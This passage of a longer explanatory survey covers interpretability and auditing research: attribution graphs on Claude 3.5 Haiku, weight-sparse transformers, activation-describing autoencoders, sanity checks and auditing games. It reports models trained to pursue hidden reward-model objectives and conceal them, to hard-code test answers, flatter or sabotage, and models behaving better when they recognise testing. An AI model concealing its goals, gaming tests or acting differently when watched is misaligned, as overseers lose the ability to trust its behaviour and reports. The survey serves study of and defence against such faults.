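Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first have identified the state.

The graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut that bypassed Texas. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted a group that the researchers labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which also promoted "say Austin".

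Lindsey and colleagues finalized the labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

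In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They took California features from a second prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer, so the state features must have had a causal role. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this pathway.

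Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

The method fails on several kinds of prompt, including those where the interesting step lies in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. When asked when the Second World War ended and given three dates to choose from, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but doesn't show why the model preferred that date. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to measure what each attention head contributes to a connection, which recovered some of the missing steps. Error terms can also hide the explanation. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the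 scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not determine why the model refused. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented fact, a researcher may need to know why an "unable to answer" feature was inactive.

The replacement may also reach the same output by different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the gap grew substantially over further layers.

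### Training models with mostly zero weights

The methods above untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle during training. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread its representation of a concept across the network.

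The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level, with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. At equal error, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

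One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron activates on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to check by hand, as in the loan model.

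Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the most useful result in the paper for an assessor, because an explanation of the circuit led the researchers to a fault that nobody had seen in testing.

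A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the leading models. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked those three because they seemed simple. A bank that already has a conventional model would learn nothing about it by training a sparse one. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside "bridges", which translate activations to and from an existing model at each layer, but the results are preliminary.

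### Describing activations in words

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations directly. In *LatentQA*, researchers instruct a model to behave in a certain way, record its activations, and train a second model to answer questions about them. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles and found that the oracles improve if they first learn to reconstruct the text around an activation.

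An assessor can ask an oracle about the property of interest, such as whether the model suspects a test. But researchers can train the oracle only on cases where they know the answer, and the question may suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a fairly simple recipe and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about an activation from a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

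Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, preferred a method that needs no known answers. Their natural language autoencoder has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Both start by learning from summaries of ordinary text. The reconstructor then trains to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², while the verbaliser trains by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

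FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3–0.4, and full training raised this to 0.6–0.8.

Training rewards only reconstruction, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

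The descriptions still contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were right more often than those that did not. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such comparison for a claim about what the model believes.

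Changing the activation gives some indirect evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and the couplet switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

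A description of one activation also leaves out the steps that led to it. In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, a slower method, which showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

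Training requires two more models, one of them as large as the original, and each token examined needs a new paragraph of text. Assessors may therefore examine only a sample of tokens and miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of 50 random tokens per response detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the response did. The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that applies one fixed matrix per layer, averaged from gradients, to list words for the concepts an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by filtering out noisy gradients, which made it more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

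### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was no longer concentrating on a full account of how neural networks work. Such an account had proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text was making progress. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

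Lindsey's other reasons have more to do with the models than the methods. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also now have real incidents to examine, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

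Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on translating a model's internal activity into text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

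## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can sound right and still be false. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, who has income 5, debt 2 and a flagged postcode, that the debt was too high for the income. A loan officer would find this reasonable. But the model approves the same income and debt at an ordinary postcode, so the explanation doesn't describe what the model did. Feature labels and written descriptions of activations carry the same risk.

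Researchers have several ways to catch a false explanation. The weakest is to randomise the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. A stronger check is to change an input or an activation and compare the result with what the explanation predicts. The strongest is to use the explanation to prove something about the model's performance on every possible input.

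### Randomising the model

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, were an early target of the randomisation check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

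Maps made from plain gradients changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. An engineer who relied on these maps to debug a classifier would see roughly the same picture whatever the fault was.

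With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the amounts assigned to pixels, but the outline of a bird in one test photograph remained visible after much more of the network was randomised. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself can be seen in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

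The choice of test images matters too, because if an image contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a fairer test with two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. An assessor should therefore pick inputs on which a true explanation and a false one would look different.

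### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, need the same check. Researchers usually grade a feature's label by giving it to a language model, which tries to pick out the text that activates the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these grades would drop if the underlying network had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of several open Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the original and random networks and graded 100 features from each.

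The grades for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. The grades then fell to near chance.

The control suggests that the good grades come from features for single words, which are easy to label. An autoencoder can find these features even in a random network, because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. One feature in an untrained network was most active on the word "trainers". Its label began with "nouns denoting people who train others", although one of its three top examples was about Asics running shoes.

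In later layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words than the random networks' features, which mostly responded to one or a few. The grades did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average grade is not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction started at random, and training could move it only a limited distance. On activations from the open model Gemma 2 2B, this version scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It was also as good at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak.

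These near-ties are less damaging than they seem because the restriction was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the features could still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In a similar autoencoder, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

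Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. This matters most to an assessor looking for hidden behaviour, because a feature for a backdoor's trigger would be among the rarest in the model.

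### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Even a real feature may not help with an assessor's task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to handle new jailbreaks better than one that could use any pattern in the activations.

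Instead, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, scored 0.999 on the new examples. This score is the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features fit them but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

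Some of the loss came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations. A linear probe trained on the copy lost 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 on new ones. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims for autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than a linear probe. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to stop a classifier from relying on gender, and they had not needed examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. The DeepMind side replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept a useful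 tool should find, and that the decision to change direction rested on other failures too.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before training the final detectors, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues add that other researchers have found such flaws with ordinary probes. A linear probe is therefore the better first choice for a behaviour that an assessor can already label, though an autoencoder may still suggest behaviours that nobody thought to label.

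### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people can be wrong to read feature attributions as predictions, as they often do, when the attribution method is complete and linear. For example, a higher income may not raise the score even if income has a positive attribution. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the total difference from the baseline. It is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model adds up separate functions of its inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

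Two models that use only income show the problem. Model A's score is 0.6 × income. Model B's score equals income up to 4, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both give a score of 0 at a baseline income of 0 and 3 at an income of 5, so a complete method must assign 3 to income in both. But a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score in model A and reduce it in model B.

The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave near an applicant. If the set of possible models is rich enough, it contains one that behaves each way and receives the same attribution. Any test that uses only the attribution therefore satisfies

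specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance, across models, of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Flipping a coin does as well as using the attribution, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem applies only when the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question and the possible models include ones that bend outside that range, as model B does. Neural networks normally meet both conditions. A bank that knows its model is a straight-line function can ignore the theorem, because the attribution gives the right answer.

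A more serious objection is that the theorem describes the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce a model like B. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

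Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. With n random queries, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries required rises steeply when several inputs can change together. With ten inputs, a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The limit L is also a strong assumption for a model that somebody may have tampered with, because a backdoor can make the output jump when one small detail changes, so L could be enormous.

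*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, when some inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful to the model, stable across training runs and complete. Suppose the bank's form asks for both annual income and monthly salary. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on salary. A ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about at least one of the models, or leave the two inputs unranked. An assessor of a single fixed model can accept an unstable ranking, but must produce a new one whenever the bank retrains.

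### When several explanations pass

Mechanistic explanations make more detailed predictions than attributions because they also describe what happens when activations change. To test one, a researcher makes the same change in the explanation and in the model, then compares the outputs. Patching h2 to 0 for the refused applicant raises the score by 2, as the postcode explanation predicts, whereas the bank's explanation, excessive debt, predicts no change. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such changes for which the explanation and the model give the same output.

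More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against every group of hidden units. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto its units.

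They then started from circuits instead of algorithms and found 85 parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly on its own. On average, each part had 536 consistent interpretations of what its units did. In a larger set of experiments, no network had exactly one explanation, and widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number found this way from 38 to 910,000.

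These counts partly reflect a loose standard. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers by itself, so two "different" circuits might differ only in a connection that does nothing. The minimality test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small would rule out many of these. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, which provide few ways to distinguish the explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four functions did not reduce it further. Language models perform far more tasks, so fewer rival explanations may fit them.

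But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. The bank can use either of two explanations if they agree about every applicant and every change it might make. If they disagree about an untested applicant, at least one is wrong about a decision the bank may have to make. In practice, the bank can look for a case on which the explanations disagree and run it through the model.

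### Proving a bound from an explanation

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A good explanation can make the proof much shorter. Suppose incomes and debts in the loan model are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and there are 100 postcodes, ten of them flagged. The bank wants to know how often the model follows the bank's official policy, which is to approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2. Checking every possible applicant would take a million runs.

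An explanation can replace most of those runs:

- **Ordinary postcodes only.** The explanation is that, at an ordinary postcode, the score is income minus debt, or 0 if that is negative. The weights confirm this, so the model follows the policy for every applicant at the 90 ordinary postcodes. The explanation doesn't cover the flagged ones, so the proof must count them all as errors. The model's accuracy is at least 90%.
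- **The full mechanism.** The explanation adds that a flagged postcode lowers the score by 2. The model then breaks the policy only at flagged postcodes, when income exceeds debt by exactly 2 or 3. That happens for 195 combinations of income and debt at each of ten postcodes, or 1,950 applicants in a million. The accuracy is 99.8%.

The better explanation gives a tighter bound, and neither proof needs a million runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses this idea to grade explanations. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers convert an explanation into a program, called a verifier, that takes the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A poor explanation can make the minimum too low to be useful or the calculation too long to be practical, but it can't make the guarantee false.

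Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, that output the largest of K numbers. Running every input would prove the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and K = 4 there are already 16.8 million inputs. By using different amounts of understanding of the networks, the researchers found shorter proofs that still gave a lower bound on accuracy, and they could judge how faithful an explanation was by how tight its bound was. They could not significantly shorten one part of the calculation, which concerns what the attention heads copy to the output. They also learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks worked.

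A model can have a high minimum accuracy and still be unsafe. The loan model's figure is 99.8%, but it wrongly refuses 1,950 applicants, all of them from flagged postcodes. A backdoor that affects one input in a million would lower the figure even less. To rule out a backdoor, an assessor would need to prove a claim about the worst input rather than the average.

The networks in the study had a single layer, with attention but no feed-forward blocks. The main obstacle to scaling up is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation rarely accounts for every weight exactly, and the errors left over are often small and have no pattern. A proof has to assume that they all push the output in the wrong direction. If 100 of these errors can each change a score by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a change of 10, although with random signs they would usually add up to about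 1 or less. In a deeper network these allowances compound from layer to layer until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, which would give a more realistic figure but no guarantee.

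## Auditors' results on models with planted faults

Proofs based on explanations have so far covered only very small networks. For larger models, researchers can test the auditors instead. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams look for the fault without knowing what it is. The first team knows the fault, so it can score the others. The US government's TrojAI programme scores backdoor detectors in a similar way.

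### A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of human raters. The team trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, whether or not it suited the user.

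Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe two stages of training. In the first, the researchers trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

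Concealment was consistent with the objective, because one bias on the list gave an extremely low score to any response that admitted such flaws. Because the second stage left out five biases, researchers could check whether the model had learned a general objective or just 47 separate habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with a simpler form of training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The resulting model also exploited biases left out of its training.

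The original model took several months to build, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Four teams then investigated it. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team "a few days".

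Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* explains that auditors used the autoencoders' features to trace the model's odd behaviour to the invented documents, sometimes after semantic search (searching the data by meaning) had failed. In other cases, semantic search worked about as well.

Another technique, which needs no access to the weights, is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The researchers had trained the model to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant, so the simulated user sometimes revealed it (in 1.2% of samples). A related technique, in which the model continues a third-person description of an assistant behaving oddly, revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that concealment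 training had reduced both rates to nearly zero in the replication.

The game supports the case for giving auditors more than black-box access, but it included only four teams. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered.

### Repeating the game with AI agents

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic replaced them with AI agents that chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar models.

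The agents' results help separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. If so, it would be of little use when the fault came from very rare data or from no particular document.

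Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a repeat of the game using a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words and was trained only on generic text. Agents with no access to the model's training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

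This result depended on the researchers' choice to read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An ordinary auditor could not have made that choice so easily. Descriptions of a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the objective behind them.

Agents with only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the training data. Those with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stage and mostly searched there.

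### AuditBench

A tool may succeed on one model only because it suits the way that model was built. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that testing on a handful of hand-built models can't rule this out. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them.

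The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. To make the model conceal the behaviour, they collected responses in which it disclosed the behaviour and rewrote them to remove the disclosure. The weaker method trained the model on the rewritten responses, and the stricter method also penalised the original ones.

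The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers tested the effect of adding one tool at a time. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of the 13 set-ups, including chat alone, 16 times on each target. These are some of the results.

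| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the response, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

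The helper model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The three best tools all need the helper model, and none of them uses the audited model's weights or activations.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stricter concealment training, the tools did worse than chat alone by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The AuditBench agents had no training data to search, so a suspicious feature could not lead them to an incriminating document, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2025 game.

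The auditors' success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the tool. Auditors who had the model continue raw text, with the helper, succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Those models had trained on raw text, so the tool prompted them for the kind of material that described their behaviour. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

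### When auditors misread the evidence

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without the agent reaching the right conclusion.

One model had learned to hard-code test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code and did not check for hard-coded answers. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

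Agents also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without the helper, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted them. Changing activations to make a model more honest often made it report faults it did not have, and the agents then investigated these false reports. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that did not have the summaries.

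The tools worked best when the evidence suggested an obvious next test. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents then compared how it treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training.

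More capable agents may narrow the gap, but a larger audit at Anthropic had a similar problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts in a version of Anthropic's normal pre-release audit. Petri's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and statements that they intended it, but its overall summary omitted this. The sabotage didn't stand out in the average scores either, because all five models sometimes behaved erratically.

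Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, read the highest-scoring transcripts himself. He identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. This test was easier in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

### Internal evidence before release

Developers also use these tools on models without planted faults. They publish some of the findings in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks.

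Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes early versions that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about sitting up at night drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka apparently didn't cause the switch. A tool that describes activations in words and a sparse autoencoder feature both pointed to Russian several words before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne.

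The descriptions suggested that the model was giving too much weight to the user's supposed native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. The internal evidence thus led them to look for a specific data error, which they later found and which is much easier to correct than unexplained behavior.

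Internal evidence can also count against an alarming explanation. When Opus 4.6 reported its own answer as the rigged calculator's, features related to deception were active, so Anthropic's researchers considered whether the model was deceiving the user on purpose. They traced the answer to the model's earlier calculation and concluded that the substitution was not intentional deception, although the model's activations after it answered did represent the answer as misleading.

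An earlier finding changed how Anthropic trained its next model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during that model's training. These features were active during a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

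For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of making the model more aware of being tested, including scenarios that gave it a chance to commit serious misconduct. The change worked only in part. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, suppressing the relevant representations now increased misbehaviour only slightly, though the tests for the two models were not identical. Suppressing random features sometimes had a similar effect, so part of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

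### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. AuditBench models were also easier to audit if they had learned from descriptions of their behaviour, and the data may contain no such description of a natural fault.

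In another respect, planted faults may be harder to find. AuditBench models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Nobody had trained Opus 4.6 to hide its language switching, and anyone could see it. Researchers train models to conceal planted faults because they worry that future models might learn to hide faults on their own, but they do not know how closely trained concealment resembles the kind a model would learn by itself.

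Auditors in most games also know that there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it is not penalised for wrong ones. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the auditor would wrongly accuse a sound model. The sabotage game included two benign models, too few to estimate that rate. Bowman thought each might be a saboteur, partly because one had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

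The main argument for planted faults is that the right answer is known. Anthropic uses them to measure how much its auditors catch, while accepting that artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative. Researchers can sometimes confirm a natural fault after finding it, as they did with the language switching, but they can't count the natural faults they missed. AuditBench recommends testing tools on many kinds of planted fault, since nobody knows which kind is closest to the faults of future models.

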